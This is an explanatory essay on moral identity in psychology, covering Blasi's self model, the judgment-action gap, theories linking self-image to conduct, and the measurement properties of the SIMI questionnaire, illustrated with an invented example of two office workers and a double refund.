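# Moral identity and whether a moral self-image predicts conduct

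## Moral identity and the gap between self-image and conduct

Moral identity is the degree to which being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. Some people would hardly recognise themselves if they became dishonest or cruel. Others sincerely value honesty and kindness but base their sense of self mostly on something else, such as their profession. The psychologist Augusto Blasi introduced the idea in the early 1980s, and researchers have since used it mainly to predict behaviour. Krettenauer and Hertz (2015), in *What Develops in Moral Identities?*, counted 77 studies that measured moral identity and behaviour separately, and the vast majority found a small to moderate relation between the two. The relation is harder to interpret. Seeing themselves as good may lead people to act well, but they may also see themselves that way because they already act well or because the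 belief is flattering. The same doubt now applies to AI systems that describe themselves as honest and caring.

### The judgment-action gap

Blasi was responding to a difficulty in the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, the American psychologist whose theory of moral development had shaped the field. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas and asked them what was right and why. In the best known, a man must decide whether to steal an expensive drug, the only one that can save his wife's life. Kohlberg scored people's justifications and placed each person at one of six stages of reasoning. He expected good reasoning to carry over into action. *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as saying that "he who knows the good chooses the good". He did not think reasoning was enough by itself, as Aquino and Reed point out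 in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002). But reasoning was the centre of his theory, so it mattered how well it predicted action.

Moral reasoning has had a middling record of predicting conduct. Blasi reviewed research on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) and found support for a link between reasoning and action, with qualifications in every area. Darnell and colleagues cite his work for the figure that reasoning accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in moral behaviour. Psychologists call this shortfall between reasoning and conduct the judgment-action gap.

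Someone who sees themselves as honest may still keep quiet about a billing error in their own favour. Hardy and Carlo (2005), in *Identity as a Source of Moral Motivation*, observe that a moral motive is usually one of several, and that a person can know the right course, feel drawn to it and still choose another. Moral reasoning and moral emotions such as empathy are each only moderately related to moral action. Van den Berg (2023), in *Moral Values, Behaviour, and the Self*, compared people's stated general values with volunteering, informal care, compliance with Covid-19 measures and meat-eating, and found weak to very weak relations throughout. A value specific to eating meat predicted meat-eating somewhat better.

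Blasi proposed moral identity as the missing motive for acting on moral judgments. He argued that people want to act in keeping with who they think they are, so a moral judgment should motivate someone more strongly if being moral is part of how they see themselves.

### Two people who describe themselves alike

Suppose Ruth and Martin work in the same accounts office. A month ago, both strongly agreed on a questionnaire that being honest and fair is an important part of who they are. Now a supplier has refunded each of them £600 twice by mistake, and no one else is likely to notice. Both think it would be wrong to keep the second refund, but only Ruth sends it back.

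Aquino and Reed define moral identity as a self-conception organised around moral traits. Their widely used questionnaire, the SIMI scale, was designed to measure *moral identity centrality*, the importance of being a moral person to someone's sense of who they are. People may have different virtues in mind, such as compassion or fairness, and Aquino and Reed follow Blasi in holding that being moral need not be part of a person's self-definition at all. The scale separates a private side of moral identity from a public one. *Internalization*, the private side, is how much a person cares about having moral traits, whether or not anyone is looking. *Symbolization*, the public side, is how far the person's visible activities, clothes and memberships express those traits. If Martin wears a charity's fleece to work and sits on its committee, and Ruth does neither, he may well score higher on symbolization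 even if their answers on internalization are identical.

*Moral self-image*, unlike centrality, is how moral a person currently thinks they are, and it can change quickly. Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel (2015), in *The Moral Self-Image Scale*, developed a measure of it and showed that feedback about a person's morality shifts the score. Polish researchers used the measure in *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?* to have people compare themselves with their own ideal, for instance as much less or much more caring than the person they want to be. Martin, lying awake over the £600, might care a great deal about honesty and think himself a rather dishonest man, in which case his centrality would be high and his self-image low. Researchers don't always use these terms the same way. Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, use "moral identity" for the part of a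 person's view of their own morality that other people do not share, which is closer to self-image than to centrality.

*Conduct*, finally, is what Ruth and Martin do with the money, as distinct from what either would have predicted over lunch.

Their matching answers could be misleading for two different reasons. Martin may have overstated how much honesty matters to him, which would make the measurement inaccurate. Or he may have answered truthfully, but honesty didn't determine what he did, perhaps because he was behind with the rent or because it never came to mind while he was looking at his bank balance. A single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

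### Three things that "consistency" can mean

In a 1980 review, Blasi urged researchers to clarify what consistency between moral thought and action means. The word covers at least three questions, and the answers for one person can differ without contradiction.

On average, people overestimate how well they will behave. In a study described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students in a large psychology class whether they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Ninety per cent said they would, and 61 per cent did. Other students, who knew only a few relevant facts about each person, predicted that 67 per cent would. In a similar study, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil for a cancer charity, but they expected only 56 per cent of their peers to buy one.

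The average gap between what people claim and what they do doesn't show whether those who claim more also do more. In an invented example, five people in each of two towns state how many hours a month they give to a food bank, and the food bank logs their actual hours.

| Person | Hours claimed (both towns) | Hours worked, Northtown | Hours worked, Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
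| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Everyone in Northtown overstates the hours they work by two to four, but ranking them by their claims gives the same order as ranking them by the hours they actually work. In Southtown the average claim is exactly right, but individual claims don't show who works more, because the person who claims the fewest hours works as long as the person who claims the most.

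The voting study does not refute the idea that self-descriptions predict conduct, because its published percentages don't show whether students who promised to vote were more likely to do so than those who didn't. Suppose there were 100 students in the same proportions, of whom 90 promised to vote and 61 voted. If none of the ten who didn't promise voted, then 61 of the 90 who promised did, and promising predicted voting. If six of the ten voted, then 55 of the 90 did, and the two groups voted at about the same rate.

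The remaining question is whether a person behaves better on days when they think better of themselves. Suppose Ruth is consistently more honest than Martin and also rates herself as more honest. Her honesty on a given day may still be unrelated to how honest she felt that morning. Feeling virtuous on Monday could even make her a little careless on Tuesday. Researchers can find out only by measuring the same people repeatedly. Comparisons between Ruth and Martin do not establish whether improving Ruth's self-image would improve her conduct.

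### What a correlation of .2 means

Most of the evidence on moral identity bears on the comparison across people, and researchers report it as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It runs from −1 through 0 to +1. At +1 the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation at all. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average on both measures, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by a term that removes the units:

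r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the claim, y is the deed, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. For Northtown the products add up to 42 and the two sums of squares are 40 and 46, so r = 42/√1840, or about .98. For Southtown the products add up to 0, so r is 0. If everyone overclaims by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change, because the formula subtracts the average claim and that amount with it.

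Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela (2018), in *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders*, cite an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found a correlation of .20 between moral reasoning and a wide variety of behaviours. Squaring the correlation shows that moral reasoning accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in behaviour. If both measures follow the usual bell curve and two people are picked at random, the one with the higher moral reasoning score also behaves better about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

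That is close to useless for deciding whether to trust Martin with the petty cash, but it matters across large numbers of people. If 10,000 people are split into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, the higher half will contain roughly 600 more people whose behaviour is better than the median than the lower half will. Some relations are stronger. Férriz Romeral and colleagues pooled 72 studies of officially recorded youth crime, with 9,819 young people, and found a correlation of −.336, meaning that better reasoning went with less offending. That raises the chance of winning the bet to about 61 in 100. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be smaller.

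### What could produce the correlation

If people who score high on moral identity do behave better, by whatever margin, this could happen in three basic ways.

A moral self-image may shape conduct. Ruth sees the second refund, thinks "I'm not someone who keeps this", and sends it back because of that thought. This interpretation made the concept of moral identity appealing.

Conduct may shape the self-image. Ruth's parents made her return things, she kept doing so, and at some point she noticed that she was an honest person. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, on whose work Kohlberg built, thought that children's moral understanding generally follows their actions. "Thought always lags behind action," he wrote in a passage that Darnell and colleagues cite. The direction of influence is also uncertain in the offender studies. The correlation was somewhat stronger for young people in institutions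 than for those whose offending was measured by questionnaire, though the difference could be due to chance. Férriz Romeral and colleagues suggest that living among other offenders may itself encourage young people to suspend their moral standards, in which case some of their poor moral thinking came after the crime.

A third factor may also shape both moral self-image and conduct. A strict upbringing or a circle of scrupulous friends might make someone honest and also make her describe herself as honest, without the self-description affecting her conduct. The wish to look good can also produce a correlation when people report both their values and their deeds. Those keenest to make a good impression will inflate both answers, even if they behave no better than anyone else.

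If only the second or third account is true, changing a person's self-image would not change what they do. Ruth would return the £600 even if someone persuaded her that she was a bit of a crook. Her self-image could still predict her conduct very well, just as a fuel gauge predicts when a car will stop even though moving the needle adds no petrol. So no correlation, however large, can settle whether a moral self-image affects conduct. The direct test is to alter the self-image and watch what people do, and the feedback studies by Jordan and colleagues show that it can at least be altered.

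The accounts can also be true together. Anne Colby and William Damon studied people with long records of moral commitment and, as Krettenauer and Hertz relate, described a process in which moral goals lead to actions that then strengthen the goals. In such a process, past conduct partly shapes the self-image, which still influences later conduct, so finding that deeds shape self-images would not prove that self-images have no effect on conduct.

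### The claim of Damon and Hart

The boldest claim for moral identity comes from Damon and Daniel Hart, who wrote in 1992 that the centrality of morality to the self may be "the single most powerful determiner of concordance between moral judgment and conduct" (quoted in Aquino and Reed). They added that people who organise their self-concept around their moral beliefs are highly likely to act on those beliefs consistently throughout their lives.

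The claim is demanding, even with the word "may" in it. "Most powerful" means that centrality must have a stronger influence than other factors, including moral reasoning and moral emotion. "Determiner" means that it must be a cause, which excludes a self-image that has no effect. "Throughout their lives" can only be supported by studies that follow people for years.

Damon and Hart used "concordance" to mean the fit between what a person judges right and what that person does, which is not quite the same as good behaviour. Suppose living by moral principle matters more than anything to someone who sincerely believes it is fine to profit from a supplier's mistakes. On Damon and Hart's view, we would expect this person to keep £600 gained through such a mistake, with a clear conscience. A study that only correlates centrality (how central morality is to a person's sense of self) with returning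 the money therefore tests a related but different claim. The two claims are equivalent only where nearly everyone agrees about what is right. Testing Damon and Hart's claim requires measuring each person's judgment, centrality and conduct, then checking whether judgment predicts conduct better among people who score high on centrality.

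## Theories of how a moral self-image could guide action

If centrality determines conduct, as Damon and Hart suggested, something has to connect people's view of themselves to what they do with a supplier's money. Blasi thought the connection was a sense of responsibility. Later psychologists added that the moral self has to be in mind at the time. Sociologists compared the process to a thermostat, and economists treated good deeds as evidence that people produce about themselves. All of these accounts can explain why Ruth returned the £600 and Martin kept it, but their predictions differ for cases where someone had been watching or Martin had given blood that morning.

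### Blasi: from "it is right" to "I must"

Ruth and Martin both judged it wrong to keep the money. In Blasi's self model (1983), that judgment alone does not necessarily motivate anyone to act. Vigani (2016), in *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, quotes Blasi's view that a judgment about what is right "remains abstract and intellectual" if the person does not relate it to himself. Martin may agree that the refund should go back without seeing it as his own responsibility to return it.

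Martin lacks a *judgment of responsibility*, the further conclusion that the act is "strictly necessary for the individual", in Blasi's words. The criteria for this judgment come from the person's identity. Vigani imagines a shopper who gets too much change from a cashier. If she identifies as honest, she will probably conclude that she has to give it back. A used-car dealer who is proud of being dishonest will conclude that he should keep it. People then act on their conclusions because they want to be consistent with themselves. Blasi called this consistency integrity, and someone who acts inconsistently has to face the possibility that she isn't the person she took herself to be.

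The strength of the motive depends on more than how important morality is to someone. As Hardy and Carlo explain, Blasi separated the content of an identity from the way a person experiences it. Two people may both regard honesty as essential to who they are. One experiences it as a given trait, like his height, that he has little to do with. The other has chosen it over competing ideals, thinks she could lose it, and feels bound to protect it. Blasi expected the second person to act honestly more reliably, though both could score the same on a questionnaire about how important honesty is to them.

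Vigani uses the model to address an old philosophical dispute over whether moral judgments motivate by themselves. She argues that only "here and now" judgments must do so, meaning judgments about what I should do in my present situation. A student in an ethics class may decide that it would be right to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, yet feel no urge to act because the student isn't in that situation. If she is right, Kohlberg's method was poorly suited to predicting conduct, because he asked people what a stranger should do about an imaginary drug, and judgments of that sort are the least likely to motivate the person making them.

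Blasi's model risks being circular. People sometimes think "I ought to send this back now" and then close the laptop without sending it. A defender of Blasi could always say that these people never really felt responsible. To test the model, researchers would have to measure the sense of responsibility before the person acts, and separately from the act.

Blasi also held that behaviour counts as moral only when it comes from conscious moral reasons. The psychologists Daniel Lapsley and Darcia Narvaez objected that much everyday social thinking is automatic, so moral behaviour would be rather rare under Blasi's definition. Blasi later accepted that the understanding behind a moral act may be "implicit and un-verbalized", but Hardy and Carlo still list automatic behaviour among the things his model leaves unclear.

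### The moral self has to come to mind

Aquino, Freeman and colleagues, in *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior*, keep Blasi's motive, the desire for self-consistency, and add a limit on attention. Over a few hours the same person may be a colleague, a parent and a friend, but can hold only some of these identities in mind at once. Psychologists call the identities active at a given moment the *working self-concept*, and in this model moral identity influences conduct only while it is one of them.

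On this view, a moral identity is a memory structure of values, traits, goals and habits of behaviour. The more central it is to someone, the more often and more strongly it comes to mind. Situations can also bring it to mind or displace it. To identify the situations that displace it, Aquino and colleagues draw on research that arranges human goals around a circle, with compatible goals close together and conflicting ones far apart. In one such map, helping people without reward lies 192 degrees from financial success, almost directly opposite. They infer that thinking about money tends to displace thinking of oneself as moral. When the two compete, they expect the identity activated by the situation to have more influence most of the time, because it is more recent and the situation keeps reinforcing it.

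This leads to two predictions that don't follow from Blasi's model. Suppose we could score the accessibility of the moral self from 0 to 100, and that Ruth normally scores 80 and Martin 30. A talk about honesty lifts both to 85, so Martin rises by 55 points and Ruth by 5. A cash bonus for cutting costs drops both to 20, so Ruth falls by 60 points and Martin by 10. Reminders should therefore mainly improve the conduct of people with a less central moral identity, and financial incentives should mainly worsen the conduct of people with a more central one. Aquino and colleagues tested both predictions in experiments in 2009.

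Aquino and colleagues also write that people low in centrality should feel no obligation to live up to a moral self-image, but then it is hard to see why reminding them of it would do much. The prediction works only if "low centrality" means that the moral self is present but seldom active. Blasi's meaning is different, because he would take it to mean that morality is not essential to the person. Someone can care deeply about honesty and still rarely think about it.

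Whether one identity displaces another may also depend on what the person can do at that moment. Doerflinger (2019), in *Motivational Aspects of Moral Decision Making*, treats moral identity as a goal that a person pursues alongside others. In his first experiment, activating the moral goal increased people's efforts towards it, but only when no competing identity goal was active. In his second, on Turkish and German cultural identity, one task served both identities and their effects added up. The second experiment didn't test moral identity, but if moral identity works the same way, ambition might make an accountant more honest in a firm that promotes people for honesty.

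### A thermostat for the self

The sociologist Peter Burke and his colleagues developed identity control theory, which holds that people act to maintain their identities. *The Moral Identity and Group Affiliation* (Carter, 2013) applies it to morality. Each person has an identity standard, which is how moral they consider themselves to be. When they act, they form an impression of how they are coming across, largely from other people's reactions, and compare it with the standard. They feel good if the two match. If not, they feel bad, which pushes them to change their behavior until the impression fits the standard.

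In identity control theory, a person's standard can sit anywhere between very immoral and very moral, and people try to correct the mismatch when others see them as more or less moral than that. Suppose Ruth rates her own honesty 8 out of 10 and discovers that her colleagues rate it 5. She should become more scrupulous, perhaps conspicuously so. If Martin's standard is 5 and a new manager treats him as an 8, he should feel uneasy too, and he may become less scrupulous. The theory therefore allows Blasi's honest shopper to be too honest for her own comfort, which Blasi's account does not.

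In this theory, a person controls the impression, and better conduct is only one way to correct it. Ruth could also close the gap by deciding that her colleagues have misjudged her, or by having lunch with people who admire her, neither of which would get the supplier any money.

Carter asked 315 students what they did and how they felt afterwards the last time they were in each of four situations, such as getting too much change in a shop or finding a wallet. Students with a high moral identity felt worse than others when they had failed to do the right thing. On a scale where zero was the average feeling, those who had not returned the wallet averaged −1.68 if their moral identity was high and −1.10 if it was low. The difference was much smaller among those who kept the extra change, at −0.62 against −0.48.

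These results fit the theory's account of emotion, but the wallet figures are weak evidence. Fewer than 30 students said they had kept the wallet, and since only 35 per cent of the sample had ever found one, many respondents were imagining what they would do and feel. The survey also contains no evidence that students who felt bad went on to behave better, which is the step that would make the moral self-image a cause of conduct.

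### Good deeds as evidence

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole start from the premise that people are unsure how moral they are. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a survey of the research that followed, describes an identity as a set of beliefs about oneself. People form these beliefs partly by observing their own behaviour, much as a stranger would. A good deed is then evidence of good character, and someone may do it partly to provide that evidence. This is ordinary concern for reputation when the evidence is for other people, and self-signalling when it is for oneself.

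The theory that Ruth sends signals to herself assumes that she will forget her motives. When she decides, she has some sense of how much the supplier's loss matters to her, but next month she will remember only that she sent the money back. If she could recall her motives perfectly, returning the money would teach her nothing about herself, and she would have no reason to do it for the sake of evidence.

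Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, turn this into a model of a single decision. In a simple form, a person acts if

ve − c + m[E(v | act) − E(v | not act)] > 0

Here v is the strength of the person's moral motivation, e is the benefit to others and c is the personal sacrifice. E(v | act) is an observer's estimate of v after seeing the person act, and E(v | not act) is the estimate after a refusal. The weight m is how much the person cares about the difference between the two estimates. The observer can be a colleague or the person's own later self.

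Suppose returning the refund has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 5. Ruth has a moral motivation of 6 and doesn't care about her image. Martin has a moral motivation of 2 and gains 4 in image by returning it, but only if colleagues are watching.

| | Moral motive (v × e) | Cost | Image gain | Total | Returns the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, alone | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Ruth, watched | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
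| Martin, alone | 2 | 5 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Martin, watched | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

Martin's gain of 4 has to come from what his colleagues would believe about him. Assume that half the office is like Ruth and half is like Martin. When people are watching, everyone returns the money, so colleagues learn nothing from the act, and their estimate of anyone who returns it stays at the average, 4. If Martin refused, they would lower their estimate of him to 2, because only someone like him would be tempted to refuse. Returning the money therefore keeps their estimate 2 points higher, and if Martin's weight on image is 2, he gains 4. He gives up 5 so that his colleagues will think he is average, and the conduct that would distinguish him from Ruth happens when nobody is watching.

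Unlike this example, the 2019 model gives image the same weight for everybody, and that weight is small enough that the less moral type never acts morally. Martin would therefore keep the money even with a colleague watching. The model also allows for temptation by dividing the cost c by β, which is 1 for someone with full self-control and lower for everyone else. At β = 0.8, Ruth's cost of 5 feels like 6.25, which is more than her moral motive of 6, so she too keeps the money. In that case, some concern for her image could help the supplier by leading her to return it.

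A good reputation weakens the incentive to act. In the stricter model, for example, motivations could be 6 and 2, with a cost of 5, full self-control and a weight on image of 0.5. If observers start with an estimate of 4 and expect nobody to act, a refusal leaves a person's reputation at 4, while a good deed raises it to 6 and adds 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1 to the value of acting. The more moral type then acts when 6e − 5 + 1 is above zero, so the benefit to others, e, must exceed about 0.67. If her reputation already stands at 5, the deed adds only 0.5 and the benefit must exceed 0.75. She would do a favour worth 0.7 in the first case but not in the second, although she cares about other people equally in both. Bénabou and colleagues connect this result with moral licensing, and the reverse, extra effort from people with a poor reputation, with moral cleansing.

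Bénabou and Henkel also describe a process that has the opposite effect. The more someone has put into an identity, for instance through years of activism, the more they value continuing to believe in it, and the more they then put in. A theory that allows for people doing either less or more after a good deed is hard to refute unless it specifies in advance which to expect.

### Where the predictions differ

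Bénabou and colleagues make the predictions about visibility, reminders and prior reputation, and Aquino and colleagues also make predictions about reminders. The other entries in the table are inferred from the mechanisms.

| Situation | Blasi's self model | Accessibility | Identity control | Image concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out | Little change | Little change, unless the audience was what brought morality to mind | Weaker correction, because other people's reactions are missing | Worse conduct if the person wants others' good opinion; less change if they want their own |
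| A moral reminder | Better conduct if it makes the person see the duty as theirs | Better conduct, mostly where centrality is low | Conduct moves towards the person's own standard, high or low | Better conduct, because image weighs more |
| A recent good deed | More of the same | More of the same while the moral self stays in mind | Less effort if the praise went beyond the standard | Less effort if the deed has secured the person's image |
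| Criticism of the person's character | Amends, if the person thinks the criticism is fair | Better conduct if it brings morality to mind | More effort from people with a high standard, little from those who agree with the critic | More effort, to repair the image |

A recent good deed tests these theories much better than criticism does, because nearly all of them allow for improved conduct after criticism. If Martin gave blood this morning, the wish to be consistent should make him more likely to return the refund this afternoon. If he acts to establish his good character, he has less reason to return it, because giving blood has already established that.

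Anonymity distinguishes Blasi's model from concern for reputation, but not from self-signalling. When Ruth returns the money in secret, she may feel responsible for it, or she may be proving to herself that she is a good person. Knowing whether she wants to learn how her choices affect other people would help distinguish these motives. Someone who feels responsible should want to know, while someone protecting a favourable self-image may prefer not to, because ignorance lets them act selfishly without having to remember that they chose to.

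Jason Dana and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2007, which Bénabou and Henkel describe. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking the $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74 per cent took the $5. Other participants didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the stranger, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked, and 87 per cent of those who didn't click took the $6.

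The experiment was small, with 32 people deciding whether to click, but later studies found the same pattern. An analysis of 22 studies with 6,531 participants found that 40 per cent avoided the information. To test how much of this avoidance self-image explains, Christine Exley and Judd Kessler added a condition in which the larger payment went to a third person, so that choosing it would not be selfish. Many participants still didn't click. Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounted for between 19 and 34 per cent of the avoidance. Inattention or confusion may explain some of the rest.

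### Is it selfish to protect a moral self-image?

Suppose Ruth thinks "I'm not someone who keeps this" as she sends the money back. She is thinking about herself and not about the supplier, whose money it is. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this fault as moral self-indulgence, in which a person's attention has moved from the people affected by an act to their own virtue. In 2004 the psychologist Larry Nucci raised a related worry, that Blasi's model made morality into a form of ethical egoism, the doctrine that people ought to do what is good for themselves. If Ruth is honest to avoid betraying herself, she seems to be acting for her own good.

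Blasi's reply, which Hardy and Carlo quote and accept, was that a person with a moral identity still does the right thing because it is right. The wish to avoid self-betrayal is an additional motive, and it doesn't corrupt the first one, because the identity was built on "the person's caring about morality as it objectively is". If Ruth kept the £600, she would betray her concern for what she owes other people, and she can't preserve that concern just by thinking well of herself.

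Two imaginary cases show the difference. In the first, Ruth learns that a colleague has already repaid the supplier. She should be relieved if she cares about the supplier's claim, and a little disappointed if she wanted to be the one who did it. In the second, a pill would let her keep the money and remember having returned it. Someone who wants only to believe that she is honest has reason to swallow the pill, but the person Blasi describes does not, because she would still have taken the supplier's money.

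In the economists' rule, the charge of self-indulgence applies to the image term, m[E(v | act) − E(v | not act)], so it does not apply to Ruth, whose m is zero. The place of Blasi's additional motive in this rule is less clear. An economist would probably count the wish to avoid self-betrayal as concern for self-image and include it in m. Blasi would have to disagree, because on his account the betrayal is just as real even if Ruth forgets it by Friday.

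His reply is convincing about the people it describes, but it doesn't show how many such people there are. The participants who declined to click a free button suggest that some people who behave well in plain view are protecting an image. Many people probably have both motives. They will return the supplier's money whichever motive is stronger, and which one is stronger will show only when treating the supplier fairly means looking bad, as when Ruth has to admit that she caused the double refund.

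## Questionnaires that measure moral identity

To find out whether Ruth returns money because of her moral identity, researchers need to measure how much being moral matters to her. Most use the SIMI scale, which had more than 2,800 citations by 2021, according to *How relevant for you is to be a moral person?*, the Polish study that translated and tested it. Much of the evidence on Damon and Hart's claim therefore depends on how people respond to the scale's ten statements.

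### Nine traits and an imagined person

Aquino and Reed asked 228 business students at the University of Delaware to list the traits of a moral person. The students gave 376 different answers, which Aquino and Reed reduced to 19 traits by merging synonyms. They kept the nine that at least 30 per cent of the students had mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. They then asked 137 other people to rate how necessary each trait is for being a moral person, on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty averaged 4.8 and fairness 4.5, but generosity and hard work averaged only 3.5.

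Aquino and Reed use the list of nine traits as a prompt, so it doesn't need to define morality precisely. It includes "hardworking" and "friendly", though many people would call a lazy, unfriendly man moral if he kept his word. Aquino and Reed assume that moral traits form a network in memory, so reading these nine brings to mind whichever moral traits a particular person cares about.

Respondents read the list and picture someone with these traits, either themselves or somebody else. They imagine how that person would think, feel and act, and then rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Aquino and Reed started with 13 statements, seven of them adapted from earlier questionnaires on ethnic identity. They gave these to 363 students and ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They found two groups, internalization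 and symbolization, and dropped two statements that didn't fit cleanly into either. They later dropped a third, about buying products that communicate the traits, because the remaining ten fitted the answers of 347 Delaware alumni better.

Here are the ten statements in paraphrase, with invented answers from Ruth and Martin. Researchers subtract the answer to each statement marked R from 6, so agreeing with it lowers the respondent's score.

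| Statement | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| **Internalization** | | |
| Being like this would make me feel good | 5 | 5 |
| Being like this is an important part of who I am | 5 | 5 |
| I would be ashamed to be like this (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Being like this doesn't much matter to me (R) | 2 | 2 |
| I strongly want to be like this | 4 | 4 |
| **Symbolization** | | |
| My clothes show that I am like this | 1 | 4 |
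| My hobbies show it | 3 | 3 |
| What I read shows it | 3 | 2 |
| The organisations I belong to show it | 2 | 5 |
| I take an active part in things that show it | 2 | 5 |

Ruth and Martin each score 23 on the five internalization statements, an average of 4.6. On symbolization, Ruth averages 2.2 and Martin 3.8. A researcher who averaged all ten statements would give Ruth 3.4 and Martin 4.2, and would conclude that Martin, who kept the supplier's £600, has the stronger moral identity.

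Only one of the internalization statements mentions who the person is. The other four are about wanting the traits or how it would feel to have them, and a surgeon whose identity rests entirely on surgery could truthfully score the maximum on all four. Aquino and Reed also tested a statement calling the traits an important part of "my sense of self", but dropped it because people's answers also correlated with symbolization. A high internalization score is good evidence that someone values being moral, but weaker evidence that morality is central to their identity.

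### Little room at the top

Nearly everyone wants to be honest and kind, so nearly everyone scores high on internalization. The alumni averaged 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 on symbolization. An internalization score is the average of five whole numbers, so it moves in steps of 0.2, and almost everyone above the alumni average must have scored 4.8 or 5. Ruth and Martin, at 4.6, are average. A woman who has given a kidney to a stranger could score at most 0.4 higher than they did, and so could a colleague who ticks "strongly agree" whenever a statement sounds nice.

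Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. *Dimensionality, Item Response Theory, Effect Size Attenuation, and Test Bias Analyses* (2022), a study of 2,108 people, is the most detailed check of how much damage it does. The study confirmed the two subscales and found no redundant statements and no gender bias. Internalization distinguished less well between people at the high end, which weakened its correlations with 31 other measures slightly more than it weakened those of symbolization. The researchers also thought the scale had too many response options, but they considered both faults minor.

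The ceiling effect is therefore a minor problem when comparing ordinary people, but a bigger one when distinguishing a decent person from an exceptional one. It may also vary by country, since internalization scores averaged only about 4.0 to 4.2 in the four Polish samples.

### Stability over a month

Aquino and Reed gave the scale to 148 students twice, four to six weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated .71 for symbolization but only .49 for internalization. People's private commitment to being moral seemed less stable than the clothes, hobbies and memberships that express it, although internalization should change slowly if it captures something at the core of the self.

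Aquino and Reed took these figures as support for their view that moral identity is not a fixed trait and becomes more or less salient in different situations. But they had also written that an identity deeply linked to someone's self-conception tends to be relatively stable, so any retest correlation would probably have been consistent with at least one of the two statements.

The crowding at the top offers a duller explanation. Suppose that nobody's moral identity changes, but each person's score wobbles a little at random from one month to the next. Then

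retest correlation = 1 − (variance of the wobble ÷ variance of the scores)

Among the students, the standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) was 0.5 for internalization and 0.6 for symbolization. If the random variation in each person's score has a standard deviation of 0.35 on both subscales, the formula gives 1 − 0.35²/0.5² = .51 for internalization and 1 − 0.35²/0.6² = .66 for symbolization. Both are close to what Aquino and Reed found. The calculation is rough because the published standard deviations are rounded, but it shows that internalization could look less stable simply because people's scores lie closer together.

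The two subscales differ little in stability over a shorter interval. Jordan and colleagues gave the scale twice to students in the Netherlands, at least 15 hours apart. The retest correlations for both subscales were between .75 and .80, even though most of the students had received made-up feedback about their morality or recalled a good or bad deed in between.

If the monthly changes are only noise, they reduce any correlation between internalization and later behaviour to √.49, or .7, of its true size, so a true correlation of .30 would show up as .21. If the changes are real, and Ruth did care less about honesty in March than in February, researchers can predict her conduct better by measuring her moral identity shortly beforehand.

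### Wanting to look good

Aquino and Reed suspected that many people would exaggerate, to please the experimenter or because people generally think well of themselves. They compared SIMI scores with a measure of impression management, which picks up people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. The correlation was .18 for internalization and .26 for symbolization, which means that impression management shared about 3 per cent of its variance with the first and 7 per cent with the second.

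That is fairly reassuring about how the scale ranks people, but not about the level of the scores, because everyone could be overclaiming by the same amount, as in Northtown. The check is also flawed because a truly scrupulous person may score high on a measure of impression management, so some of the correlation could come from people who are telling the truth.

Exaggerating is harder on a reaction-time test such as the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, words for "me" share a key with moral traits, and in another they share it with the opposites of those traits. Someone who strongly associates herself with morality should be quicker in the first round. Aquino and Reed gave this test to 124 students a month after the questionnaire, and the students were on average about 400 milliseconds faster in that round. This advantage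 correlated .33 with internalization and .11 with symbolization, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. If the two correlations were actually equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

The private subscale seems to measure something that people can't easily fake, but it is less clear what. The test measures how closely people associate themselves with moral traits, which is closer to thinking they are moral than to caring about being moral. It also pairs "me" with pleasant words in one round and unpleasant words in the other, so a student who just likes himself might score high.

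Aquino and Reed also compared questionnaire scores with self-descriptions that people wrote without a list to work from. They had 160 high school students in Florida fill in the questionnaire. Two months later, in one of several weekly writing assignments, the students described who they were and what mattered to them. Three judges rated how moral each self-description was, and the ratings correlated .39 with internalization and .28 with symbolization. The students could have written about football or their families, so this is good evidence that the scale reflects how people think of themselves, though not that their view of themselves is accurate.

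### Two subscales that measure different things

The two subscales correlate at about .4 but relate differently to other measures. Among fewer than 50 business students, Aquino and Reed found that internalization correlated .32 with the sophistication of moral reasoning, while symbolization correlated only .05. Religious belief correlated .13 with internalization and .27 with symbolization. *Moral Identity Predicts Adherence to COVID‐19 Mitigation Procedures Depending on Political Ideology* reports that in the United States and New Zealand, people with higher internalization tended to be more liberal and people with higher symbolization more conservative. Adding the two subscales together can therefore hide opposite patterns.

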